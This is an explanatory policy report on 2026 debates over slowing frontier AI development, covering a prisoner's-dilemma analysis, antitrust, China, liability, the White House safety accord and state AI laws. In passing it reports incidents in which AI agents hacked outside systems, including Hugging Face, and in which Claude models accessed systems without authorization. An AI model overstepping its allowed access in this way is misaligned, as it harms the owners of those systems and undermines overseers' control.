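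Mark Zuckerberg kept Meta out of the talks. He wrote that each company has "the responsibility and incentive" to train at a safe pace, and that companies already face "significant liability" for harm. Meta was spending heavily to catch up with the leading companies, and a shared limit on the pace of development could have made that impossible. Zuckerberg was also disagreeing with Meta's chief scientist and its director of alignment, who had both signed the July statement.

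Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly all of these companies, took the most sweeping position, saying, "The market forces are already there — we don't need any new laws." He believed each company should hold a product back until it is confident that customers will appreciate it.

The accord that six companies signed at the White House at the end of the month set no speed limit.

### Shares and customers

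Nvidia's shares fell and those of its largest customers rose on Monday, September 14, the first trading day after Amodei's essay. This is roughly what would happen if investors expected a slowdown. Meta's shares rose even though its chief executive opposed the plan.

Nvidia's shares were falling before the essay came out. Trump also attacked the plan on the same day, which gave traders who thought he could prevent a slowdown a reason to buy chip stocks. They may have dismissed his remarks, heard them too late, or been reacting to something else. A careful estimate would compare the shares of chip makers and similar companies hour by hour, but even that could not fully separate the essay's effect from that of the dispute it started.

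The promises by Anthropic and OpenAI worried some of their start-up customers, according to Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*. Hornstein found the effect on the two companies' share sales unclear. The customers may have worried because start-ups that build products on another company's model often plan around the next, better version.

In July, Axios put the share of the US stock market tied to expectations about AI at roughly 40%. A long slowdown could therefore affect many people who have never bought shares in an AI company, including those whose pension funds hold the whole market. That also gives politicians a reason to oppose a slowdown, regardless of whether the safety case is right.

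### "You could just stop"

Sinofsky and Sacks both pointed out that the companies could slow down without anyone's permission. They were right about the law, and ABC News made the same observation. OpenAI had briefly done so when it paused parts of its model development after the July incident.

The signers answered that a company that slows alone loses. A game with two companies illustrates the reasoning. Each must choose to slow or race without knowing what the other will do. If both slow, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they share the market but run greater risks. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The table shows the results for one company, and its rival faces the same choice.

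| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

The company does better by racing whether its rival slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, when both could have had 3 by slowing down. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Wildeford described. Freedom to slow down does not help either company, because both had it from the start.

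The game has only one round, but real companies choose again with every model. A company could slow down as long as its rival did, and start racing as soon as it caught the rival cheating. The rival would then gain 1 (4 instead of 3) in each round before it was caught, and lose 2 (1 instead of 3) in each round afterwards. Quick detection leaves the rival worse off for cheating, which is the best argument for embedded evaluators. But this works only if there are later rounds. The threat of later losses would not deter a company that could win the whole race by automating AI research first.

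The critics' argument is stronger against companies that had already promised to stop in certain circumstances. In August Senator Bernie Sanders quoted such companies' policies in a letter to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, which Mowshowitz reproduced. In 2025 OpenAI said it would "halt further development" of an AI with "critical" abilities until it had strong safeguards, and Meta said it would stop work on a model whose critical risks it could not reduce. OpenAI's policy did, however, allow it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures, but it dropped that promise in February 2026.

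OpenAI's promise faced a test in August, when the company treated its GPT-6 Astra model as having reached the critical level, locked it down and took extra precautions. It released the model on September 3. OpenAI may have put adequate safeguards in place by then, but it decided for itself what was adequate.

The companies could also do a lot that would hurt them much less than falling behind. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation estimated, while admitting he might be wrong, that only about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 researchers were working on how to keep self-improving AI safe and under control. If he was close, OpenAI could have multiplied this work several times over while reassigning less than a tenth of its researchers. John Schulman, one of the signers, wanted companies to start designing a way to coordinate before the government got involved. The AI Daily Brief was harsher, saying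 that people so senior could have proposed a date or a first draft of the criteria.

So the critics were right that the companies could do more by themselves, but this does not show that they could slow the whole frontier alone. Sacks told the companies to "agree" not to build superintelligence, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

### Slowing together and antitrust law

American antitrust law lets a company slow down on its own, even if it hopes that its rivals will follow. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, including most that fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge others case by case, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

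Competitors can usually share information about accidents, pay for joint safety research and write technical standards. They must not use this work as cover for discussing prices or product plans, or write standards that serve mainly to keep others out. Competitors may also lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt other companies, so neither the July statement nor Amodei's essay broke any rule.

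A promise among rivals to improve their products more slowly carries much more antitrust risk. It looks like a limit on output or quality, and a good motive may not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional rule against competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the society could not defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition was dangerous. An AI company that defended a slowdown agreement by saying that racing was dangerous would be making a similar argument.

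*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways for developers to pause when tests find dangerous abilities. The four methods carry different legal risks, and the paper identifies antitrust law as a major obstacle.

| Version | How it works | Likely antitrust position |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Lawful if the decisions are really separate |
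| Collective agreement | Developers agree to pause under set conditions | Risky without government approval |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests several developers' models, and all pause if any model fails | Also risky, because companies whose models passed must stop too |
| Legal duty | A law requires tests and a pause | No antitrust problem in obeying the law |

Hammond proposed a way around the problem in August. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows companies to make voluntary agreements for national defense under government supervision, and gives them a defense against antitrust suits over what they do under those agreements. Federal officials used it in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. Hammond wanted narrow protection for a group of AI companies that would share safety practices, pay for independent tests and enforce delays. The government would have to sponsor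 such an agreement, but in September the president called the idea a conspiracy.

Sacks's word "cartel" is accurate in one respect. In the game, both companies earn more when they slow together, and they would gain just as much if they didn't care about safety. Customers would wait longer for better models and might pay more in the meantime. But Amodei also proposed letting outsiders inspect the companies and asking the government to make the rules compulsory, which cartels don't usually do.

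A regulator could distinguish a safety agreement from profiteering by its terms. An agreement that limited only dangerous training, ended when the tests were passed and left prices alone would be hard to explain as profiteering. Sacks's description would fit an agreement that capped the number of developers or let the leading developers set tests that only they could pass.

His complaint also applied to only part of the plan, since embedded evaluators need no antitrust exemption. Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for an exemption before working on safety. Companies that fear antitrust law have a reason to ask for the government's help with joint limits, but that fear does not excuse them from doing what they can alone.

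### China

Trump objected that a slowdown would let China take the lead, as others had in July. The economist Christian Catalini asked then why China would wait if American companies paced themselves, and the entrepreneur Xiaoyin Qu expected China's next leading open-weight model to arrive on schedule. The day before the statement came out, China's commerce ministry had accused the United States of "AI hegemonism", so China did not seem ready to cooperate.

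If American companies slowed alone, they would lose ground. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best American company is eight months ahead of a Chinese rival. If it cut its pace by a quarter while the rival continued at the old American pace, its lead would shrink by three months a year and last two years and eight months. If it cut its pace in half, the lead would last 16 months.

Amodei's claim that a coordinated strategy could win the time he wanted without giving up the American lead is true only if China also slows or something else holds it back. If the lead was only eight months and American companies delayed their most dangerous models by a year, a Chinese company would reach that level of capability four months before them.

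To hold China back, Amodei asked in July for stricter enforcement of export controls on chips and for action against distillation, in which a company trains its model on the output of a better one. Distillation also weakens the China argument, because if Chinese developers partly learn from American models, they will progress more slowly when those models do.

On China's leaders, Amodei relied on an analogy with arms control. American and Soviet negotiators capped the number of missiles without taking away either side's ability to deter an attack. He argued that each country would likewise lose little by slowing AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast." The comparison is uncertain because inspectors can use satellites to count missiles, but nobody has yet shown that they can reliably measure another country's AI research. The July signers were asking for help with this measurement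 problem.

The China argument is therefore a good reason not to slow down alone for long, but it is a weak argument against developing ways to verify a joint slowdown, since that work would not delay any American model. Ball thought the United States and China would be enough to start with. A president who expects China to cheat has more need of a way to detect it, and refusing to look for one leaves racing as the only option.

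Trump's argument also assumes that being first is an advantage. That is true if the country can control the AI it builds, but if the signers are right about the danger, a country doesn't gain much by being first to build a model it can't control.

### Whether markets and liability are enough

Zuckerberg, Huang and Sacks all argued that companies already have enough reason to be careful. The game can represent this by subtracting L from a company's payoff whenever it races, where L is how much more the company would pay in liability damages, on average, if it raced than if it slowed.

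| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 − L | 1 − L |

If its rival slows, a company now gets 4 − L from racing and 3 from slowing. If its rival races, it gets 1 − L from racing and 0 from slowing. Slowing is therefore better in both cases when L is greater than 1. If L is 1.5, for example, racing brings 2.5 or −0.5, so both companies slow without an agreement or a regulator. If L is only 0.5, racing brings 3.5 or 0.5, so both still race.

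The argument is sound, then, if L is large enough, which requires several things at once. Somebody has to notice the harm and trace it to a company's model. The victims must be able to sue and convince a court that the company is responsible, even if a criminal misused the model or the model did something nobody told it to do. The company must have enough money or insurance to pay. Its managers must expect all this when they decide how fast to train, even though the lawsuit may come years after they have left.

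Suppose, using invented figures, that one unit in the game is worth $10 billion and that racing adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster costing $2 trillion. The expected damage is $20 billion, so L would be 2 and the companies would slow. But if a company could pay only $400 billion before going bankrupt, its expected cost would be $4 billion and L would fall to 0.4. If the victims also had only a 50% chance of winning, L would be 0.2. The same limit on what a company can pay weakened Anthropic's 2024 proposal to rely on liability in California. Compulsory insurance would raise L by making the company pay for the risk in advance, if an insurer would sell it.

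U.S. courts have not settled whether strict product liability covers software. The EU will treat software as a product from December 9, 2026, according to Constantin, who presents this as Europe's version of the approach Sacks prefers. A victim will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. The EU rules compensate only individuals, so they would not have helped the companies that OpenAI's agents hacked. They also cover only products on the market. If a model does damage in a company's own tests before anyone has bought it, victims would have to rely on other law, such as negligence.

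Sacks worried that an approval process would replace liability, because a company could point to its license when somebody sued. Legislators could prevent this by stating in the law that approval is not a defense. Licensed drivers are still liable for the accidents they cause, which weakens his comparison with the DMV.

The market forces Huang cites work well for faults that customers can see, because customers leave if a model gives bad answers or deletes files. Those forces have much less influence over risks to people who aren't customers, or risks that arise inside the company during training. The start-up customers' reaction suggests that some market pressure even favors speed.

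Fear for its own survival could affect a company the same way liability does. In August the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that working on more capable models at a frontier company was no longer rational for anyone. He denied that the companies faced a prisoner's dilemma, because the danger was so great and because one company's decision to stop would make it easier for others to stop. In the game, his claim means that racing lowers the racer's own payoff by more than 1 even if no court gets involved. Mowshowitz did not yet agree but was less confident than he had been two weeks earlier. Most executives evidently expected a smaller loss, since they went on training models.

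### Critics who want public rules

Some critics thought that Amodei's plan left too much to the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believed that Amodei's concern was genuine but came second to Anthropic's business. He wrote that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares, and that every part of the plan would benefit the company.

Karpf concentrated on the evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who work inside large banks. But those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose fines. Karpf compared the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. He also asked who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator at the next desk who earns a fifth of that will probably apply for one of those jobs, and an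 evaluator who earns the same will probably depend on the industry's money.

Critics on both sides had doubts about METR, the testing group that Amodei named as an example. Sacks questioned its independence, and Karpf quoted another critic, SE Gyges, who wrote that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

Until a government makes evaluators compulsory, Anthropic can remove them whenever it wants. This is the most serious weakness in its promise, because the company had already dropped its promise to pause. Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei asked governments to make evaluators compulsory for his rivals.

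The funding problem is easier to solve. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main federal supervisor of national banks, charges the banks fees, but it employs the examiners and decides where to send them. Hassabis's model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body funded by brokerage firms. It has power over them because the law requires most of them to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. Either arrangement would answer most of Karpf's objections to the evaluators, but both would require a law.

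Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, argued that the commission could already do much more, without a new law, to hold AI companies liable for harm. If she is right, whether Zuckerberg's claim about "significant liability" holds depends partly on officials who have chosen not to use their powers. Sanders preferred legislation, and told the three chief executives in August that if they did not act, he and his Senate colleagues would.

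## The White House accord of September 2026 and the Senate bills blocked around it

On September 29, 2026, 17 days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and six companies signed a one-page safety accord at the White House. The companies agreed to monitor their models and to let outsiders check the monitoring, but they did not agree to slow down. The same day, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill that would have imposed legal duties on AI developers.

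The text is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term he had just ordered federal agencies to adopt for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed while Altman was giving a speech at the company's developer conference. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 White House commitments, were not among the six signatories.

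### Four layers of control

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reproduces much of the text. It describes "four layers of controls and audits":

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
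2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes a separate assessment of whether the monitoring works.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved in the first three layers and sees that the company fixes what they find.

Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the clause about hacking follows a series of incidents at three of the signers. Taken literally, the clause promises too much, for the reason Howard gave when he objected to "ensure" in the venture capital pledge.

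The structure resembles the way large public companies audit their accounts, with internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of the board. But an accounting firm checks the books against standards that the company did not write. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose a company scans only one in every thousand of its AI agents' sessions for signs of hacking. If the scanner runs as designed, the auditor could truthfully report that it is operating as intended.

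The accord says that companies "should implement" the four layers. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) overstates this by using "must" and saying that the document "mandates" the controls. In the accord's closing sentence, however, the signers go further than "should" and write that their companies are "committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it. The accord is therefore a promise, but the original text gave no date for keeping it.

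The accord also did not name a penalty or anyone to enforce it. Companies do not have to publish their audits, and auditors report their findings to the board committee, so the public might learn of a bad result only if the company disclosed it or someone leaked it. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace the directors on even an independent committee.

The accord also sets no threshold at which a company must stop. Five of the six signers had promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a limit they had set. Under the 2026 accord, companies commit only to fixing the issues they find, with no definition of an issue and no indication of whether training continues in the meantime.

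### What happened to the call for pacing

Advocates of pacing had asked for much more. Most of the requests in the table come from Amodei's plan, and the verification request comes from the employees' July statement.

| What the advocates wanted | What the accord contains |
|---|---|
| Evaluators inside each company, with access like that of employees | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no terms on access |
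| Evaluators who report incidents | Reports to a committee of the company's own board |
| A legal duty on every developer to admit evaluators | A remark that later laws may make sense |
| Common safety standards | Regular meetings to work out standards and best practices |
| A limit on the rate of unchecked progress | Nothing |
| Government-backed work on the tools to pace AI | Nothing |
| Negotiations with China and other authoritarian states | Nothing |

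The accord omits the requests that would have limited the speed of development, along with the international work needed to verify a slowdown. It includes weaker versions of the requests for inspection and shared standards. It goes further than Amodei's plan in one respect, by giving the board of directors a defined role.

People who had attacked pacing two weeks earlier could sign or praise the accord without changing their minds. Zuckerberg had written that each company has the responsibility and the incentive to train at a safe pace, and the accord opened with a similar statement, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Huang had said that market forces were enough, and the accord created no law. Sacks had objected to a cartel and an approval process, and the accord included neither.

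This resemblance suggests that the opponents got their way, but it doesn't show how. According to the public record, Trump rejected a slowdown on September 14, the executives met him at the White House on September 29, and the document they signed did not mention one. There is no public record of who wrote the text or who asked for an omission. Meta or Nvidia may have refused to sign anything stronger, or the White House may never have offered it.

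Other explanations involve no lobbying. A text that needs seven signatures tends to include only what the most reluctant signer will accept. Antitrust law also gave the companies' lawyers a reason to keep out a speed limit, while a promise by each company to audit itself carries much less legal risk.

### "A start"

The signers and the White House disagreed almost immediately about what the accord had achieved. In a post on X, Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety, which Basu interprets as treating the matter as finished. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Duball reports that Zuckerberg also called it "a start" and added that it wasn't "the only thing we will ever do".

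The phrase "a start" did not commit Amodei or Zuckerberg to a particular next step, and they probably had different ones in mind. Amodei had asked governments to require companies to use outside evaluators, while Zuckerberg had argued that companies already had enough reason to be careful.

The text is compatible with all three views. It says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which Amodei could cite if he asks for a law. But "these steps" are the controls and audits, so a law that codified them would not limit the pace of development. The sentence also includes no date or condition for legislation and no promise that the companies would support it. The signers of the 2023 commitments at least described them as lasting until regulation replaced them.

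Outside observers were divided too. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the framework "in many ways a positive step" toward self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* makes the opposing case about voluntary measures in general, arguing that they were never meant to be permanent and that treating them that way could lead to a decade of promises with nobody accountable for breaking them.

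### The bills blocked in the Senate

When the companies signed their accord, Congress had a stricter alternative in a bill from Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia. The bill would have required developers to provide access to their models 45 days before release and to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours in some cases.

Warner's bill would not have paced AI in Amodei's sense, because a company could have kept training its next model during the 45-day wait before a release. The wait would also have done little about models that cause damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The bill's duty to report incidents was more relevant to that danger. Its ordinary deadline was generous compared with the 15 days California allows and the 72 hours New York's law will allow, but the accord does not require companies to report incidents to the government.

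Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected to Warner's bill on September 29. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, had earlier blocked an AI bill from John Kennedy, a fellow Republican from Louisiana, so the disagreement did not simply follow party lines.

Both objections were to requests for unanimous consent, in which a senator asks the Senate to pass a bill immediately, without the usual debate or a recorded vote. The bill passes unless a senator objects. After an objection, its supporters can still take it through a committee and onto the floor, where they usually need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate and then a simple majority to pass it.

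An objection therefore shows only one senator's view. The other 99 might all support the bill, or most might oppose it and be glad that a colleague objected first. Even a bill with broad support has poor odds under this procedure. If each of the 99 senators other than the sponsor independently had a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that nobody would object would be 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%. Sponsors know this, and some make the request mainly to force an opponent to object in public.

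The objections still mattered because time on the Senate floor is scarce, and a bill that cannot pass quickly may never get a vote before the Congress ends in January. Even without the objections, the House would have had to pass each bill, and Trump, who opposed federal AI legislation, could have vetoed it. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House task force report on AI and that consensus was "elusive," according to Duball.

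The timing of Cruz's objection is consistent with crowding out but is weak evidence for it. Direct evidence would be a statement in which Cruz gave the accord, or companies' complaints about the bill, as his reason for objecting. He held his general position before the accord. In 2025 he proposed the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules.

Cruz also chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, which planned to take up frontier AI legislation itself, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. A committee chair may object to a colleague's request simply to keep control of the subject. Paul objected before the accord existed, so he cannot have been relying on it. He often opposes new federal powers, which would explain his objection without any influence from the industry.

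The accord may have affected Congress less visibly, by giving undecided members a reason to wait. Duball calls it a "stopgap" to federal legislation. But ARI reports that each of the three leading developers had published a blueprint for a federal law, and Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in October. Evidently, not every signer thought the accord had settled the question of federal legislation.

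### Whether companies can police themselves

Trump praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen among developers and argued that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. That argument fits poorly with the accord, whose third layer depends on outsiders assessing the companies' work. Developers do know their models better than anyone else, and a regulator would need years to hire people with the same skills, but an auditor who can assess that work for a board of directors could also do it for a regulator.

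The record of self-policing in 2026 is mixed. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models accessed outside systems without authorization, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. These disclosures count in favor of self-policing, since a company that cared only about appearances might have kept quiet. But they also show that the companies' precautions had failed and that the public had to rely on the companies to learn of the failures.

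The strongest evidence against the accord came out on the day it was signed. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the company's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Duball's summary of the emails, executives pressed for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

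The accord addresses that failure by letting a safety team report to an independent board committee without going through executives. This would work only if the directors understood the team's warning and were willing to delay a product, and the accord contains no rule requiring a delay.

Trump expected law enforcement to deal with any harm a model did. "I believe we are going to nab them," he said, naming the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which Khan thought could already hold AI companies liable. Criminal hacking laws usually depend on what a person intended, and police and intelligence agencies are better suited to catching people who misuse a model than to dealing with the incidents that led to the accord, in which the break-ins began in the developers' own tests and no criminal was using the models.

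Civil lawsuits might fill part of the gap. Plaintiffs in a San Francisco class action accuse OpenAI of breaking California's computer fraud law in the Hugging Face incident, and argue that the company cannot defend itself by saying the model acted autonomously. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its share-sale filing. Unpredictable liability can make a company more careful, but it gives managers little idea of how much care is enough.

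Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks would take strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers, because the public bears the harm from their decisions. This is the main theoretical objection to self-policing. The accord doesn't resolve it, because better internal controls help a company find the risks but still leave the public to bear the harm.

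In June the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI describes the result as a de facto licensing scheme. The accord does not mention this power or specify when the government would use it again. In practice, companies policed themselves and the government occasionally intervened, with no published rule for when it would do so.

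### How companies kept the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues' study of the 2023 White House commitments, which also had no enforcer, is the best test of self-policing so far. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence on each indicator for 16 companies, making 480 decisions in all. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

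A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple, which had joined a year later than most, lowest at 13.3%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 44.6%. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better.

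Five of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord are in the study. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7%, Meta 66.7% and Nvidia 50%. The five companies, including OpenAI, averaged 71%, well above the average for the whole group. The sixth, xAI, did not sign the 2023 commitments, so it has no score.

Companies did best on watermarks and other ways of identifying AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92.2%. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks, which raised the average. The eight that did make them averaged 83.9%, still the best result for any promise.

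The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and none got full marks. The paper gives the average as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The lower figure fits the individual scores. Three companies met two of the three indicators and the other two must have met one each, which makes eight points out of a possible 48, or 16.7%.

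The second layer of the 2026 accord requires companies to "empower an internal team". In 2023 they had promised to empower their trust and safety teams, but only Google and Inflection published enough to show that the team had real authority or resources. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information about risks with the government. But all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. This pattern supports Huang's faith in market forces only where safety measures also help sales.

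The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. The companies had promised to publish reports on their models, but they had not agreed to make their other evidence public, and secrecy about how they protect model weights can be sensible. A company that scored zero may therefore still have good security. Scores can also be too high, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta got its point for protecting children because it had partnered with child safety groups, although its encrypted messaging prevents the detection of some abuse.

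The study also cannot show what the promises changed, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of similar companies that did not sign. A company that scored 80% might have done the same things without signing. A fair conclusion is that leading developers visibly kept most of their promises without enforcement, and that outsiders could not verify many of the remaining ones, including some of the most important for security.

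Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each kind of company, and open to public checking, for example through a report, six months after signing, on what each company had done. The accord falls short on all three. Its four layers are the same for a chip maker as for a frontier developer, and it requires no public report.

### The December deadlines

The accord became more precise after it was signed. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that a White House task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton helps lead, adopted its charter in mid-October. On December 3, the task force met representatives of the six companies, and they agreed on the first dates.

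| Deadline | What each company, or the group, is to have done |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| December 31, 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Published a roadmap for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity |
| End of January 2027 | Set minimum standards for internal controls |
| January 2027 | Arranged reviews by the board |

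The roadmap appears in a report by the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, and the board reviews appear in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The news site Semafor said that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The meeting makes the promises easier to check, since a company either has an auditor on January 1 or it doesn't. But *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that companies still face no penalty for missing a date.

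The minimum standards could fix the accord's biggest technical weakness, which is that auditors can measure a company only against its own intentions. How much the standards help will depend on who writes them and whether they are public. The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the standards are ready, so the first contracts may have to leave open what the auditors will test.

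It is unclear whether any of the six had hired an auditor by early December. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised in September to admit outside evaluators, and those evaluators might satisfy both promises, since the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator". But the accord does not define independence. A company can choose and pay its auditor and decide whether to renew the contract, which leaves unanswered Karpf's question about who should pay the evaluators.

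## The fight over state AI laws and the 2026 elections

The White House accord did not affect state laws. In early December 2026, California's SB 53 was in force and New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect on January 1. Illinois legislators had passed a transparency bill, SB 315, with Anthropic's support, according to Amodei's June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Congress had passed nothing comparable. Since 2025, much of the industry has tried to get Congress to override such state laws, and AI investors, executives and companies put tens of millions of dollars into the dispute in the 2026 elections.

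### Why a company that signs pledges may want preemption

The combination of a national pledge and federal preemption suits a developer. The pledge gives it one set of promises for the whole country, often in wording it helped choose. Preemption would leave those promises in place while removing the power that state laws give attorneys general to sue.

A company could want one federal AI law in place of state laws for reasons other than avoiding regulation, and still want that law to be strict. A developer trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere, so a California rule about testing also affects people in Ohio, who had no vote on it. Following one set of rules also costs less than following fifty.

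But a company can also cite a pledge to argue for overriding state laws, on the grounds that somebody is already handling the problem nationally. OpenAI used the 2023 White House commitments in roughly this way when it opposed SB 1047. If state laws were overridden, developers' remaining obligations would depend on whether Congress added duties of its own.

| | Congress adds no safety duty | Congress adds a safety duty |
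|---|---|---|
| **State laws stay** | Companies follow state laws | Companies follow federal law, plus any stricter state law (a federal "floor") |
| **Congress overrides state laws** | Companies follow their own promises and general law, such as negligence | Companies follow federal law only (a federal "ceiling") |

If a developer loses control of a model and somebody is badly hurt, SB 53 requires the company to report the incident to the state or risk a penalty. If Congress overrode SB 53 and put nothing in its place, the company could keep the incident secret. Under the White House accord, its auditor and a committee of its board might hear about it, but the company would not have to tell any government official. An employee who told the government would no longer have SB 53's whistleblower protection. The victim could still sue for negligence, unless Congress blocked that too, but would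 first have to find out that a model was involved.

### Are two state laws a patchwork?

Supporters of preemption argue that companies cannot operate under many different state laws. An early advertisement against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The duties in California and New York are a fair test of this argument.

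| | California | New York | What satisfies both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | The same | |
| Report of an ordinary safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Report when death or serious injury is imminent | Within 24 hours | Within 72 hours | Report within 24 hours |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Send it twice |

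A company that meets the shorter deadline in each row complies in both states. Companies that signed the EU code have already agreed to report some incidents within two days, so New York's deadline is hardly new to them.

The advertisement's argument was stronger when Bores entered the race in October 2025, before amendments that December brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's SB 53. The two states ended up with similar rules without action by Congress.

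Laws in more states would add work for developers, though perhaps less than the word "chaotic" implies. If all 50 states copied California's quarterly summary of the risks from internal use of models, and each summary took one employee two days (an invented figure), a developer would spend 400 working days a year on them. That is about two full-time jobs, which a company with $500 million in revenue can afford.

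Complying would be much harder if states defined an incident differently, so that lawyers had to run 50 separate checks in the first hours of an emergency, or if each state required its own tests before a release. It would be worse still if one state required a disclosure that another prohibited. The patchwork argument is also stronger for laws on hiring software or chatbots, which can apply to companies with ten employees. So the argument supports a federal law that sets common definitions and deadlines, but it gives much less support to overriding the existing frontier laws without replacing them.

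### Attempts to override the states

The first big attempt to block state AI laws came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill, 215–214, that would have stopped states from enforcing most of them for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged the Senate to keep the ban. All four companies had signed both the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments.

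Anthropic opposed the ban. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei later described it as an attempt to stop state regulation "without instituting *any* federal legislation". In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband funding, and a compromise to shorten it to five years failed. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

The margin understates support for preemption. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once it was clearly going to fail, and some of the other 98 senators probably objected more to its length or its effect on child safety laws than to preemption itself. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, noted afterwards that the ban's backers were already planning a new version. House leaders tried to attach one to the annual defense bill late that year but gave up in early December.

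President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome, and states with such laws could lose some broadband money. It also told Trump's advisers, including David Sacks, to draft a federal law overriding state rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

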